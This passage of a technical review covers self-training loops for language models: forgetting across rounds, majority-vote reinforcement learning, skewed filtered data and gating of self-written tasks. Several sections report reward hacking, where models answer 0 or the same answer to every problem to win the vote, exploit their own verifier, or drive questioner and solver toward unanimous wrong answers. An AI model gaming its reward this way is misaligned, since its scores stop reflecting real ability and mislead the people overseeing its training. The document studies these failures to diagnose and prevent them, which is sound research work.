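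Four numbers determine the result. The strength s is the variance of the inputs along the signal's direction, compared with 1 in every other direction. The number τ is p/n − 1, the signal's size is r², and the variance of the label noise is σ². The risk, or expected squared prediction error, is the sum of a systematic part B, which comes from forgetting, and a stochastic part V, which comes from noise:

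R_t = B_t + V_t

B_t = r²s [1 − (s/(s + τ))^(t+1)]²

V_0 = σ²/τ + τsr²/(s + τ)²

V_t = V_(t−1)/(1 + τ) + τr² s^(2t+1)/(s + τ)^(2(t+1)) for t ≥ 1.

The last term in V_t is a small amount of fresh random error from each round's particular inputs.

With s = 25, τ = 1, r² = 1 and σ² = 4, there are twice as many features as examples and the labels are noisy. Each round halves the stochastic error from earlier rounds and keeps 25/26 of the signal.

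| Round | Forgetting (B) | Noise (V) | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.04 | 4.04 | 4.07 |
| 1 | 0.14 | 2.05 | 2.19 |
| 2 | 0.31 | 1.06 | 1.37 |
| 3 | 0.53 | 0.56 | 1.09 |
| 4 | 0.79 | 0.31 | 1.10 |
| 5 | 1.10 | 0.18 | 1.28 |
| 8 | 2.21 | 0.06 | 2.27 |

(The entries are rounded separately.) The risk is lowest after round 3. By round 8 it is higher than it was after round 1, but now almost all of it comes from forgetting. If the loop ran forever, the model would predict zero for every input and the risk would be 25, compared with 4.07 at the start.

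This U shape depends on the signal being stronger than the other directions. If s = 1, signal and noise fade at the same rate, and the formulas reduce to

R_t = r² + [σ²/τ − r²/(1 + τ)] / (1 + τ)^t.

The sign of the bracket then determines whether a round reduces or increases the risk. With a lot of noise, every round reduces it, and the model keeps improving as its predictions shrink to zero. Every round increases the risk when there is very little noise, so neither case has a best round in the middle.

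Wu and colleagues also extend the formulas to several signals of different strengths. With τ = 1, a signal of strength 25 still has 85% of its size after round 3, while one of strength 2 has only 20%. The overall risk can therefore be lowest long after the weaker signals have mostly disappeared. Similarly, a language model might lose its rarer skills while its average score is still rising, which would make skewed training data more dangerous.

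### Estimating the best round without new labels

Wu and colleagues' method can find the lowest point of the curve in this setting using only the original noisy data. It extends generalized cross-validation, which estimates a model's error on new data from its errors on the training data. Training errors are too small because each label pulls the model's prediction towards itself. To correct for this, ordinary generalized cross-validation divides each training error by 1 − h, where h is the average strength of the pull. With h = 0.8, an error of 0.1 becomes 0.5.

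After further rounds, the original labels still influence the model, but less directly. The extended method computes a corrected error for each original example:

(label − round-t prediction) + M_t × (label − round-0 prediction).

The multiplier M_t is the pull that remains after t rounds, divided by 1 − h. For t = 0 this gives the ordinary formula. The average of the squared corrected errors estimates the risk plus σ². Since σ² is the same in every round, the round with the lowest estimate should also have the lowest risk. Wu and colleagues prove that the estimate converges to the right value as the numbers of examples and features grow together. In their simulations, the estimate followed the U-shaped curve, including its lowest point.

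Nobody can apply this formula directly to a language model, because computing M_t requires the exact matrix that takes the first model's weights to those of round t, and only a linear procedure has such a matrix. Practitioners have to use a labelled held-out set instead.

### How far the linear theory applies

The U shape persisted under less simple assumptions, in simulations where the features' strengths decreased gradually. Wu and colleagues also trained ResNet-50, an image-recognition network, on CIFAR-10 with noisy labels. At a moderate noise level, the test error fell and then rose over the rounds. At a high noise level, it kept falling for longer, as the theory predicts.

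Language-model loops differ from all of these experiments in ways that could matter. Most loops filter their data, and filtering with an answer key adds outside information every round, which could make up for some of what copying loses. Many loops also reuse the same questions, while the theory assumes fresh inputs. Wu and colleagues name filtered labels and reused data as extensions that still need work. No one yet knows how to measure s or τ for a language model either, so the theory can't predict whether the model will peak at round 3 or round 30.

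It does show that a loop can improve and then decline even if the model never exploits its verifier or memorises its training questions. Even when each round is a fairly good copy of the last, the losses add up.

### Learning to win a majority vote

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, studied what happens when the verifier is faulty. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B by reinforcement learning with no answer key. At each step, the model wrote 32 answers to each of 16 problems, and every answer that matched the most common one for its problem got a reward of 1. They ran this on three sets of maths problems and measured accuracy on three held-out competition tests.

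Majority-vote training roughly doubled the model's accuracy at its peak, whichever training set was used. When the model trained on MATH or a collection of older problems from the American competition AIME, it roughly matched the best result of training with an answer key. On DAPO, a harder set of 17,398 problems, it reached about 75% of the final score of answer-key training. Its accuracy peaked at around 400 to 600 steps, less than two-thirds of the way through one pass over the DAPO problems, and then collapsed, while answer-key training kept improving slowly. On MATH, the collapse came after more than two passes.

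During the collapse, the reward rose suddenly while held-out accuracy fell, and the KL divergence from the original model jumped at the same point. The model had started to write almost random text followed by nearly the same final answer to every problem. This maximizes the reward, because a model that always gives the same answer always matches the majority vote.

*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a less complete collapse in Qwen2.5-3B. After 846 steps of majority-vote training on science questions, the model correctly worked out that a solution needed 68.4 grams of sucrose, but gave 0 as its final answer. It did the same after deriving the right formula for the top speed of a wheel. Both answers earned full reward. The model could evidently still solve these problems, so a fall in its score would overstate how much ability it had lost.

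On a single question, the same reward leads to the consensus trap. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that it drives the probability of the model's most likely answer to 1, whether or not the answer is right. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, show how quickly this can happen. If the majority answer has probability p and the KL penalty has strength β, the best response to the current vote has probability

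p e^(1/β) / (p e^(1/β) + 1 − p).

A complete update multiplies the odds of the majority answer by e^(1/β). With β = 1, an answer that starts at 40% rises to 64%, 83% and 93% over three updates. Real updates go only part of the way, and the proof assumes that the majority answer never changes. An experiment on 25 separate MATH problems used a related reward based on the model's confidence. Training changed whether the model's main answer was right in only three cases, and in the other 22 it only made the model more certain.

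### Why bad votes do little harm at first

Training helps with problems the model never trained on, which is hard to explain if it only makes the model surer of its existing answers. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, found an explanation by looking at whole batches of problems. All the problems in a batch contribute to the same weight update, so a wrong label has little influence even on its own problem.

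One study compared the updates that majority votes and an answer key would produce from the same answers. In the first training batch of Qwen3-4B-Base, the majority was wrong on 76 of 256 problems. The study estimated that the majority-vote update still made right answers more likely on 82% of those 76, because the other problems in the batch moved the model toward right answers.

This works because the wrong labels push the model in unrelated directions. If 76 errors of length 1 point in random directions, their sum has a length of about √76, or 8.7, compared with 76 if they all point the same way. The useful signal shares a direction across problems, so it grows faster than random errors as the batch gets bigger.

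Wilson and colleagues tested this by corrupting correct labels. In this test, whether the errors followed a common rule mattered more than how many there were. Flipping 20% of the rewards at random left the expected direction of the update unchanged. When they instead flipped 20% by targeting the longest right answers and the shortest wrong ones, the cosine between the expected update and the correct one dropped to 0.29. A cosine of 1 means the same direction, and 0 means unrelated directions. When they flipped 31% by the same rule, the cosine was −0.13, so the update pointed slightly away from the right direction.

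The gains carried over to new problems. Before training, the model's majority answer was wrong on 66 of 134 hard held-out problems. After 20 steps of majority-vote training, it was right on 13 of those 66, about three times as many as repeated sampling alone would produce. Over the whole 500-problem test, majority-vote training raised the accuracy of a 64-answer vote from 74.7% to 77.2%, while training with an answer key raised it to 84.5%.

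These runs were much shorter than the ones that collapsed, but the errors in successive updates were already slightly aligned, and over nine steps they accumulated a little faster than random errors would. The later collapse may happen because the errors stop being specific to each problem. Once the model begins to answer 0 to many different questions, the wrong votes all push it in the same direction, and a larger batch no longer cancels them. Wilson and colleagues didn't follow a run that far, so this explanation remains untested. Batch size may also matter, since they estimate that the shared signal starts to dominate at around 50 problems per batch, and Shafayat and colleagues used only 16.

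### How general the collapse is

He et al. tested five rewards that a model can compute from its own outputs, including majority vote and several measures of confidence. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on DAPO and varied the sampling temperature, batch size, KL penalty and number of answers per question. Nearly every setting eventually made the model worse. Even when they combined the most stable choices, the model still collapsed at around step 1,000.

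The rewards failed in different ways. Rewarding the total probability of an answer led to very short answers, since every extra token lowers that probability. Rewarding low average uncertainty per token led to repetition, because repeated text is easy to predict. Majority vote was among the slowest to fail. How soon training collapsed also depended heavily on the model. With majority-vote rewards, the base version of Llama-3.1-8B collapsed by step 40 and Qwen2.5-1.5B by step 200, while another 1.5B Qwen model that had already trained on reasoning examples was still stable at the end of the run.

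Small training sets prevented the collapse. Over 600 steps, models trained on 32 or 128 problems stayed stable, while those trained on 512 or more did not. Shafayat and colleagues saw the same stability when they trained on the 30 problems of a single test. They suggest this happens because a problem stops affecting the weights once all its answers agree and so get the same reward. With a small set, the answers to every problem soon agree. A large set keeps supplying problems on which the answers still disagree, and one way for the model to make them agree is to give the same answer to every problem.

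He and colleagues trained on 32 problems chosen because the model's initial majority answer was almost always wrong. The model became certain of its wrong answers, yet its scores on two held-out tests improved. This fits Wilson and colleagues' finding that a problem's own label matters little, though 32 problems are too few to establish what happens at scale.

### Changing the verifier

The clearest evidence that the vote itself causes the collapse is an experiment in which Shafayat and colleagues took majority labels from the original model once, before training, and kept them fixed. Many of these labels were presumably wrong, but the model could no longer change them by changing its answers. Training stayed stable and reached about the same accuracy as ordinary majority-vote training did at its peak. Fixed labels may have a drawback, however. Wilson and colleagues found that labels from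 the original model were nearly as accurate as fresh votes but produced much less of the correct update.

*Co-rewarding* (2025) compares a model's answers to a question and a rephrased version of it. On three Qwen models trained on MATH, the accuracy of ordinary majority votes dropped sharply, while the accuracy of votes using the rephrased questions stayed stable. Rephrasing makes cheating harder but doesn't remove the incentive, since a model that answers 0 to everything would also agree with itself on every rephrasing.

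A model can do better as its own verifier when the answer is easy to check. He and colleagues trained a model on its own grades of its solutions to Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. A solution takes some search to find but only arithmetic to check. At around step 200 the grades became less reliable, apparently because the model had begun to exploit them. They then recovered, and the share of solutions that were actually right kept rising. Training didn't collapse, even though the grades were only a little better than 50% accurate in the later part.

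### Matching the explanations to the measured curves

The plateau in *Mind the Gap* fits the solver-verifier theory well, because the measured gap had almost vanished when the gains stopped. The long decline in Wang and colleagues' fifteen-round runs needs another explanation. It was gradual, more like forgetting than the sudden collapse under majority voting. The in-house loop apparently had an answer key, and if so, wrong answers chosen by vote can't be the whole cause.

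Logging both the reward and the held-out score can help tell these cases apart. If the reward jumps while held-out accuracy falls, the model is probably exploiting its verifier, and reading the final answers will often confirm this. If the verifier is reliable and accuracy drifts down slowly, forgetting is more likely.

None of these theories covers the coding runs in *Beyond Human Data*, which overfitted their training problems. The linear theory assumes fresh inputs in every round, so it can't represent a model that memorises a fixed list of problems.

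## How narrow training data makes a model worse

A loop that keeps only correct answers trains mostly on questions the model can already solve, even when every label is right. Several research groups blame this skew for the plateau and the later decline. Their experiments show that the skew exists and that correcting it usually adds a few points of accuracy, but show less clearly whether it causes the decline.

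### How the filter skews the data

Suppose a training set has 500 easy questions and 500 hard ones, and the model writes four answers to each. If 90% of its answers to easy questions are correct and 5% of its answers to hard ones are, it produces about 1,800 correct answers to easy questions and 100 to hard ones. When only correct answers are kept, about 95% of the kept data comes from easy questions.

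Keeping at most one correct answer per question helps. Nearly all the easy questions still contribute one example each, and a hard question contributes one with probability 1 − 0.95⁴, or 18.5%, so the training set has about 500 easy examples and 93 hard ones.

| Samples per question | Easy share, keeping every correct answer | Easy share, keeping one per question | Hard questions with a correct answer |
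|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 95% | 84% | 19% |
| 16 | 95% | 64% | 56% |
| 64 | 95% | 51% | 96% |

More sampling improves the balance between easy and hard answers only with the cap, because otherwise it multiplies both by the same factor. Even with the cap, it is wasteful, since half of the samples go to easy questions that needed only one or two.

The same arithmetic applies to different ways of solving one question. If a model solves a problem by its usual method in 60% of attempts and by a rarer method in 5%, the usual method supplies 92% of the correct answers. Gurung, Whitammer and Lapata (2026), in *Strategically Diverse Sampling for Self-Training*, had the model produce a set or a tree of distinct approaches and sampled solutions from those. On difficult tasks, models trained on this data beat models trained on ordinary samples. Varied but incorrect solutions from a 4-billion-parameter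 model even made better training data than ordinary samples from a 235-billion-parameter model, so variety evidently helps even when the solutions are wrong.

### Whether the skew grows

Whether skewed data lowers scores depends on how practice on easy questions affects the model's answers to hard ones. Here are two possible second rounds for the same example, with four samples per question.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 if hard questions suffer | Round 2 if hard questions benefit |
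|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate, easy | 90% | 97% | 97% |
| Success rate, hard | 5% | 2% | 10% |
| Easy share of all correct answers | 94.7% | 98.0% | 90.7% |
| Hard questions with a correct answer | 18.5% | 7.8% | 34.4% |

If training lowers the model's success rate on hard questions, the next training set contains even fewer of them, and the model gets worse at them again. If training raises that rate, the data becomes more balanced by itself. Improvement on easy questions barely changes the mix, because their success rate can't go above 100%. If the success rate on hard questions stayed at 5%, easy questions could never make up more than 95.2% of the data.

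Restarting from the original model each round, as STaR does, doesn't break this cycle, because the model that generates the round 2 answers was still trained on the skewed round 1 data.

Nguyen, La and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox*, looked for the harmful case in reinforcement learning with an answer key. Their starting point is a formula for how one small update, on answer y to question x, changes the probability of answer y′ to a different question x′:

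change in log p(y′ | x′) ≈ η × A × K.

Here η is the learning rate, A is the advantage of the answer the model trained on, and K is the dot product of the gradients of log p(y | x) and log p(y′ | x′). K is positive when a weight change that makes one answer more likely also makes the other more likely, and negative when it makes the other less likely. Rewarding a right answer to an easy question therefore makes a right answer to a hard one less likely when K is negative. Penalising a wrong answer to the easy question has the same effect when K is positive, for example because the wrong answer resembles the right answer to the hard question.

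In one study, researchers trained a model on about 40,000 maths problems. As training went on, the model assigned less probability to correct solutions that the original model had written. Average pass@1 on four tests rose steadily, but after about 300 steps pass@256 fell below that of the original model. The drop in pass@k correlated strongly with the measured interference between problems.

A model should be most likely to get worse on questions it already rarely answers correctly. Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, explains this using the chance that a group of G samples contains no right answer, which is (1 − w)^G for a success rate of w. With groups of eight, that chance is 66% at a success rate of 5%, 92% at 1% and 98% at 0.2%. In GRPO, a group with no right answer has no direct effect on the weights, but updates from other questions still change them and can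 make right answers even rarer before the model samples enough of them to learn from. Zhou notes that an exact optimum of reward minus a KL penalty would make right answers more likely however rare they were, so the loss comes from small samples.

Zhou's experiment supports this account. Zhou sorted problems into four bands by how often the original Qwen2.5-7B solved them, then trained the model with GRPO under three random seeds. The problems it could no longer solve after training were mainly in the band with original success rates between about 0.2% and 10%. Zhou also tested a version of GRPO that differed only in keeping the model close to its original outputs on any problem where all eight samples failed. The model trained this way kept many of those rare solutions and scored higher on pass@1.

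Both studies used one continuous training run instead of separate rounds, but filtered fine-tuning has the same gap in its data. If the filter keeps no answer to a question, the model has no examples from that question to offset any changes that training on the other questions makes to the shared weights.

### Sampling more on hard questions

*Mitigating Tail Narrowing in LLM Self-Improvement via Socratic-Guided Sampling* (Ding, Xi and colleagues, 2024) examined the skew over repeated rounds of self-improvement in four models with seven or eight billion parameters. On GSM8K, the biggest gain came in the first round, and progress stopped after the third. With only one or two samples per question, three of the models ended up worse than after plain fine-tuning on the dataset's own worked solutions.

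Compared with those worked solutions, the kept answers covered fewer of the difficult MATH problems, were shorter (most often around 200 tokens), and had lower perplexity, meaning that their wording was more predictable to another language model. Ding and colleagues call this loss of rare and difficult material "tail narrowing". Their measurements compare self-written data with the original data, so they show a skew but don't show that it grows from round to round.

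They then tried to fix the problem. After eight ordinary samples per question, the loop sampled again on every question the model got right less than half the time. The brute-force version allowed up to 128 unaided attempts. The guided versions gave the model the final answer, a full worked solution, comments from a 70-billion-parameter model, or the opening steps of the worked solution, with more steps after each failure. The table gives average accuracy on three maths tests after fine-tuning on the original solutions and after three versions of the loop, with the share of training questions each loop solved in brackets.

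| Model | Original solutions | Ordinary loop | Up to 128 unaided attempts | Opening steps as hints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 21.0 | 21.5 (53%) | 23.8 (81%) | 25.9 (82%) |
| Llama3-8B | 37.3 | 36.9 (69%) | 37.6 (89%) | 41.6 (90%) |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | 50.0 | 52.2 (80%) | 52.4 (92%) | 55.0 (94%) |
| Mistral-7B | 28.3 | 25.2 (62%) | 28.3 (85%) | 31.2 (87%) |

The hints helped every model and needed only a quarter to a third as many samples as brute-force sampling. But balance explains only part of the gain, because the hints added another two to four points even though both methods solved almost the same share of the training questions. The obvious difference is that the hints contained correct reasoning steps from outside the model. Providing the final answer instead raised coverage to about 99% of the questions, the highest without a worked solution, but all four models scored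 lower than they did with the opening steps.

Unaided sampling is the fairer test of balance, and it raised the ordinary loop's scores by 0.2 to 3.1 points. But more sampling was sometimes worse. When the limit went from 64 attempts to 128, Llama3-8B's MATH score fell from 14.4 to 9.7 and DeepSeek-Math's from 33.1 to 25.8. One possible reason is that the extra attempts brought in more solutions that reached the right answer by luck.

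### Rebalancing without new solutions

A cleaner test would change only the balance of the data. Some of the same researchers came close to this a year later in *Counteracting Matthew Effect in Self-Improvement of LVLMs through Head-Tail Re-balancing* (Guo, Xi and colleagues, 2025). They ran five rounds of self-improvement on 7,980 illustrated maths problems, using two models that read pictures as well as text.

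The original problems were spread fairly evenly over five difficulty levels, but the easiest level supplied 51% of the kept answers and the hardest only 1.5%. Over the rounds, questions that the model always got right took up more of the data, and questions that it got right once in four tries took up less. Answers to the hardest problems also shrank by 56.5%, to an average of 136 tokens. They were the longest answers in round 1 and the shortest by round 5, while answers to the easiest problems stayed about the same length. A model that skips steps on hard problems will presumably solve fewer of them.

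In the rebalancing test, the loop repeated each question's existing correct answers until every solved question appeared equally often. This cut the easiest level's share from 51% to 25% and raised the hardest level's from 1.5% to 6.6%. Rebalancing raised the final score for both models, with either 8 or 16 samples per question. The gains were 2.5 to 4.9 points on problems like those in training, and 0.9 to 2.3 points on average when two unfamiliar tests were included.

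But repetition also makes the training set larger, so the model takes more training steps in each round. Capping each question at four correct answers improves the balance with less data. The cap raised the final average by about a point in three settings and lowered it by 1.7 points in the fourth. The two results suggest that imbalance lowers a loop's score by perhaps one or two points, though some of the gain from repetition may come from the extra training.

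The study includes little discussion of decline because, by the fifth round, the ordinary loops' averages had fallen by at most one point from their best.

### Rise and fall on medical questions

*Better, Faster* (Zhong, Ding and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct attempt to connect imbalance with decline. It introduces a method called HSIR, tested mainly on MedQA, a set of multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. The paper compares HSIR with STaR, which used one answer per question, and ReST-EM, which used ten. All three methods had an answer key, and in each round they retrained the original model on the new answers plus about 1,000 worked examples from DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model.

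Over five rounds with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, STaR and ReST-EM improved and then declined, while HSIR kept improving, but by less each round. Zhong and colleagues say the declines "may be due to overfitting on easy-to-learn samples". These are the accuracies for the first three rounds.

| Method | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STaR | 38.10 | 35.98 | 37.78 | 38.49 |
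| ReST-EM | 38.10 | 41.63 | 42.81 | 45.48 |
| HSIR | 38.10 | 45.33 | 46.50 | 46.58 |

ReST-EM was still improving at round 3 and had almost caught up, so its decline must have started in round 4 or 5. The test has 1,273 questions, so HSIR's gain in round 3 was a single question.

HSIR changes two things at once, so the experiment doesn't isolate easy samples as the cause. First, HSIR searches failed solutions for any point where the reasoning had already reached the right answer, cuts off the rest and has the model answer from there, which yields more solutions to hard questions. Second, it uses a score computed from the model's internal activations to remove correct solutions whose reasoning repeats itself.

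Zhong and colleagues tested the parts separately, but only for one round. On MedQA, the recovered solutions alone raised ReST-EM's accuracy from 41.63 to 44.46, and the repetition filter alone raised it to 42.66. On GSM8K, which is easier for these models, the filter helped more than the recovered solutions. This fits the idea that a shortage of hard examples matters most on hard tasks. One round can't show which part prevented the later decline, because no decline had begun.

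HSIR also uses the answer key to decide where to cut the recovered solutions, so on a multiple-choice question, a model that wavers between the options can get credit for reaching the right one along the way. Some of HSIR's advantage may come from this extra use of the key. Isolating the effect of imbalance would require running ReST-EM for five or more rounds with and without reweighting the same solutions, using the same number of training steps.

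### Higher accuracy with less variety

A model can also become narrower while its main score is still improving. Wu, Li and Liu (2024), in *Progress or Regress?*, call this self-improvement reversal. They trained three models on general-knowledge questions, two maths sets and short coding tasks, with 50 samples per problem. Some loops used fine-tuning on correct answers, some used direct preference optimization (DPO), and others alternated between the two. DPO trains on pairs of answers and makes the correct one more likely relative to the incorrect one.

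Pass@1 generally rose for four or five rounds before it levelled off or slipped. For example, Mistral-7B went from 61.8% to 72.8% on GSM8K under the alternating loop. But when its round 1 version was given up to 64 attempts at each problem the later model had learned to solve, it solved almost all of them at least once. The later rounds had mostly made the model more reliable on problems it could already solve in some attempts.

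This argument works better for maths than for the general-knowledge test. That test has five options per question, so 64 random guesses would almost certainly include the right one.

Correct and incorrect answers alike became less varied throughout, by all three measures: the share of distinct word sequences, how far apart the answers were in meaning, and the share of distinct equations in maths solutions.

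Wu, Li and Liu also tested the models trained on GSM8K on algebra problems from MATH, a harder and less familiar set. Fine-tuning and the alternating loop lowered the scores. DPO raised them, but the gap between scores on the easiest and hardest levels widened, and they conclude that the gain came at the expense of harder problems.

Their measure doesn't quite support that conclusion. It divides the difference between the scores on the easiest and hardest levels by the score on the easiest. If the easiest level rises from 50% to 60% and the hardest stays at 10%, the measure worsens from 0.80 to 0.83 even though the model got no worse at anything. Showing a real loss requires the score on the hardest level itself.

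Nguyen and colleagues later confirmed the main pattern at 256 attempts, where pass@k is much more sensitive to rare solutions, and Zhou traced the loss to particular problems. When a loop writes its own problems, the questions can also become less varied. *OpenSIR* (2025) describes such a loop with a reward for new kinds of problems. Removing that reward cut the number of distinct concepts in the questions from 5,914 to 3,328, and the solver's scores fell from 29.6 to 26.8 in maths and from 17.0 to 14.5 in general reasoning. Because only the reward changed, this is fairly direct evidence that narrow questions reduce what a loop can gain.

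### Training only on the remaining failures

Training only on questions the model still gets wrong avoids an excess of easy ones, but it also narrows the data. If the loop in the first example drops each question once it has a correct answer, the model trains on 593 questions in round 1, leaving 407 hard ones. If the success rate stays at 5%, the model finds correct answers to about 75 of those in round 2 and about 60 in round 3. Training for several passes over so few examples makes memorisation more likely.

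The leftover data is also less reliable. Suppose flawed reasoning reaches the right answer 2% of the time. If the model reasons correctly in 90% of its attempts at a question, only about 0.2% of the kept answers come from flawed reasoning, but if it reasons correctly in 1% of attempts, two-thirds do. That share rises to 96% if the harder question has four options and flawed reasoning amounts to a guess. Checking answers against a key doesn't filter out these lucky solutions, so a model trained only on its hardest questions mostly learns bad reasoning.

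Errors in the answer key build up in the same way, because a question with a wrong recorded answer never leaves the training pool. This happened in EvoCoT, which trained only on problems the model still failed. Its early peak is consistent with the concern about training only on such problems, but no comparison run kept the easier problems in, so the peak could have other causes.

Guo and colleagues ran a mild version of that comparison by removing every question that the model answered correctly in all 16 attempts. The final score on problems like those in training was 41.8, compared with 43.0 for the ordinary loop, while the scores on the two unfamiliar tests were slightly higher. Dropping mastered questions therefore made the model lose a little of what it had mastered. In *SyncLoop* (2025), the loop moved on to harder problems in its second round, and afterwards the model got more of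 the first-round problems completely wrong.

Such very hard problems often give the model nothing to train on. According to *Cog-DRIFT* (2026), earlier methods made only 1% to 4% of them solvable during training, and its own method of rewriting the problems reached 18.9% at best. *AdaSTaR* (2025) warns that a schedule favouring questions the model hasn't trained on recently will keep returning to those that never yield a correct answer, because the model never trains on them. AdaSTaR instead schedules questions by when the loop last tried them, so the loop can move on.

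Training only on hard problems can still work. Nguyen and colleagues used only problems with a low chance of success and added a KL penalty to preserve what the model could already do. Pass@k improved throughout training, whereas it declined under ordinary GRPO. But they drew on a pool of 40,000 problems and kept sampling fresh answers. A loop with only 60 questions left has neither advantage, and would probably do better if it kept some solved questions in its training data.

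### How narrowing shows in practice

Average accuracy is a poor guide to whether a model is improving. In the round 2 example where the model gets worse on hard questions, average pass@1 still rises from 47.5% to 49.5%. Pass@16 falls from 78% to 64%, and all of that loss is on the hard half.

Scores by difficulty band show this directly. The bands should come from the original model's success rates and stay fixed, because bands based on the current model would reassign questions as it changed. The original model should also be scored on different samples from those used to set the bands. If a band includes only questions that the original model solved at least once in 256 attempts, then the original model's pass@256 on those same attempts is 100% by construction, and any later model can only match that or look worse. Zhou avoided this by assigning the bands with one set of samples and measuring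 the original model with another.

Pass@k doesn't require drawing separate batches of k answers. With n answers to a question, c of them correct, the standard estimate is

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n. The fraction is the chance that a random choice of k answers contains no correct one. With 16 answers of which two are correct, pass@8 is 1 − 3,003/12,870, or 77%. Averaging over all the questions gives the score. It's best to use questions with open-ended answers, since on a four-option test 16 random guesses succeed 99% of the time. A model that had merely stopped guessing would then seem to have lost ability.

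Some warning signs appear in data the loop already produces. If a growing share of the kept answers are to questions the model always gets right, or if the hardest questions no longer yield any kept answers, the next training set will be narrower. Falling answer length is a useful sign only when it is measured separately for each level of difficulty. HSIR's answers became about 40% shorter overall while accuracy rose, whereas in Guo and colleagues' loop, answers to the hardest problems shortened the most.

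Tests outside the loop can reveal damage that none of these measures would catch. Zhong and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter model on GSM8K for three rounds with an existing DPO-based method. Its GSM8K score stayed nearly flat, at 91.4, 92.0 and 91.9, while its score on MedQA, which it hadn't trained on, fell from 52.6 to 48.4 to 41.3. The DPO version of HSIR stayed near 53.5 on MedQA.

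Some of that fall may be due to format, because GSM8K answers are numbers, MedQA answers are letters, and the grader marked any answer it couldn't extract as wrong. Counting those answers separately would show how much. The outside test also has to be one the model can do. In a companion experiment, they trained on MedQA and tested on GPQA, a four-option science exam, where the ordinary DPO loop went from 23.7 to 22.5. Guessing scores 25 on average, so the model had no measurable skill on GPQA to lose.

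## Choosing and screening the data for each round

Anyone running a loop has to decide which tasks enter the training pool, how much old data to keep, what order the tasks come in, and when to bring in outside data. Choosing the tasks matters most when the model writes its own questions, because some of them have no right answer.

### A gate on self-written tasks

In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) tested whether screening the questions matters more than the choice of reward. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base as both questioner and solver. The questioner wrote a short Python function and an input, and the solver predicted the function's output. A gate ran each function twice and admitted the task to the pool only if both runs succeeded and gave the same output. This excluded functions that crash or whose output varies, such as one that prints a random number. With the gate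 off, any response the loop could parse went into the pool.

The solver had one of two rewards. The first gave 1 for matching the real output. The second was based on agreement, so if 12 of the 16 answers to a task were the same, each of those 12 received 0.75, whether or not it was right. The questioner's reward was 1 minus the solver's success rate on eight fresh attempts, so harder tasks produced higher rewards. An attempt succeeded if it matched either the real output or the output the questioner had claimed.

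Pu and colleagues repeated the experiment with a made-up language of 15 operations, in which every program that runs returns a single integer. The table gives the final accuracy in percent. Before training, the model scored about 14% in Python and 53% in the made-up language.

| Gate | Questioner's reward | Solver's reward | Python | Made-up language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On | Real output | Real output | 71 | 61 |
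| On | Real output | Agreement | 67 | 63 |
| On | Claimed output | Agreement | 67 | 60 |
| Off | Real output | Real output | 0.2 | 50 |
| Off | Claimed output | Real output | 0.6 | 58 |
| Off | Real output | Agreement | 0.2 | 38 |
| Off | Claimed output | Agreement | 0.7 | 18 |

With the gate on, rewarding only agreement lowered the score by four points in Python and did not lower it in the made-up language. Every Python run collapsed when the gate was off. Pu and colleagues conclude that a strict gate is both necessary and sufficient for stability, whatever the reward.

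The second half of that conclusion holds only for the Python task. In the made-up language, solvers rewarded for real outputs stayed near their starting score without a gate, because the language can't produce ambiguous outputs. In Python, the pool filled with programs whose output depended on factors such as random ordering, so even a reward based on real outputs gave the solver little useful signal. That would explain why the solver stopped learning, but not why its score fell from 14% to almost zero. The way the loop scored programs with no valid output may also have contributed to the drop.

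The first half may not hold for every agreement reward either. Shafayat and colleagues' majority-vote training collapsed on competition maths problems, which have definite answers and would presumably pass any such gate. Their model had trained on at least 6,400 problems before its accuracy peaked. The solver in the gated runs trained on at most 5,600 tasks, many of them repeats from a pool that had almost stopped growing, so those runs may have ended too early to show a collapse. But the gate clearly delays collapse, because without it the solvers rewarded for agreement were unanimous and almost always wrong within about 200 steps.

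The gate checks whether a question has an answer, even when the solver gets no feedback on whether its own answer was right. A loop that writes maths word problems has no test for this that is as easy to run.

### How strict the gate has to be

Pu and colleagues then let a fixed share of the failing programs through, using the agreement reward and the questioner's claimed outputs. Accuracy on predicting Python outputs was 67.4% when they let none through, 66.8% at 5%, 65.1% at 20% and 0.4% at 40%.

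The problem showed up much earlier in the training data. With a 5% leak, the difference between the solver's agreement reward and its true accuracy jumped from 0.16 to 0.44, although held-out accuracy had hardly moved. The average over a mix of tests was a later signal. At a 40% leak, it was 32.9%, slightly above its starting value, even though accuracy on the target task had already collapsed.

In another run, the gate was strict for the first 150 steps and then had a 5% leak. By step 500 the model scored 48.1%, compared with 68.6% when the gate stayed strict throughout. Oddly, the same leak did almost no harm when it was there from the start. Results probably vary a good deal between runs, so the exact thresholds are not very reliable.

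With a strict gate, the loop runs short of new tasks. Late in training, fewer than 1% of the questioner's proposals entered the pool. The model learned quickly for about 160 steps, more slowly until about step 440 while it reused old tasks, and then hardly at all. Loosening the gate didn't help. Pu and colleagues suggest occasionally adding tasks from outside.

### Why a better-informed questioner can speed up collapse

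With the gate off and the solver rewarded for agreement, the Python run collapsed sooner when the questioner was scored against real outputs rather than its own claims, even though scoring against real outputs seems safer. Pu and colleagues call this the Grounded Proposer Paradox.

They attribute it to the kind of task this questioner writes. A questioner scored against real outputs tends to write clean, well-structured programs, and the solver's 16 answers converge faster on those. The answers can converge on something wrong, because the solver's reward is highest when all its answers match, regardless of the real output. The questioner's reward is highest when the solver's true success rate is zero, so unanimous wrong answers earn both the maximum reward.

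The evidence for the paradox is thin. It rests on the speed of one pair of Python runs, and in the made-up language the better-informed questioner's run ended higher, at 38% against 18%. Pu and colleagues also argue that agreement is easiest to reach on ambiguous tasks, which is hard to reconcile with clean tasks producing it fastest. There is stronger support for the practical lesson that checking the questioner's work won't protect a solver whose reward is independent of correctness. With the gate on, the same pair of rewards reached 67%.

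### New questions or more answers

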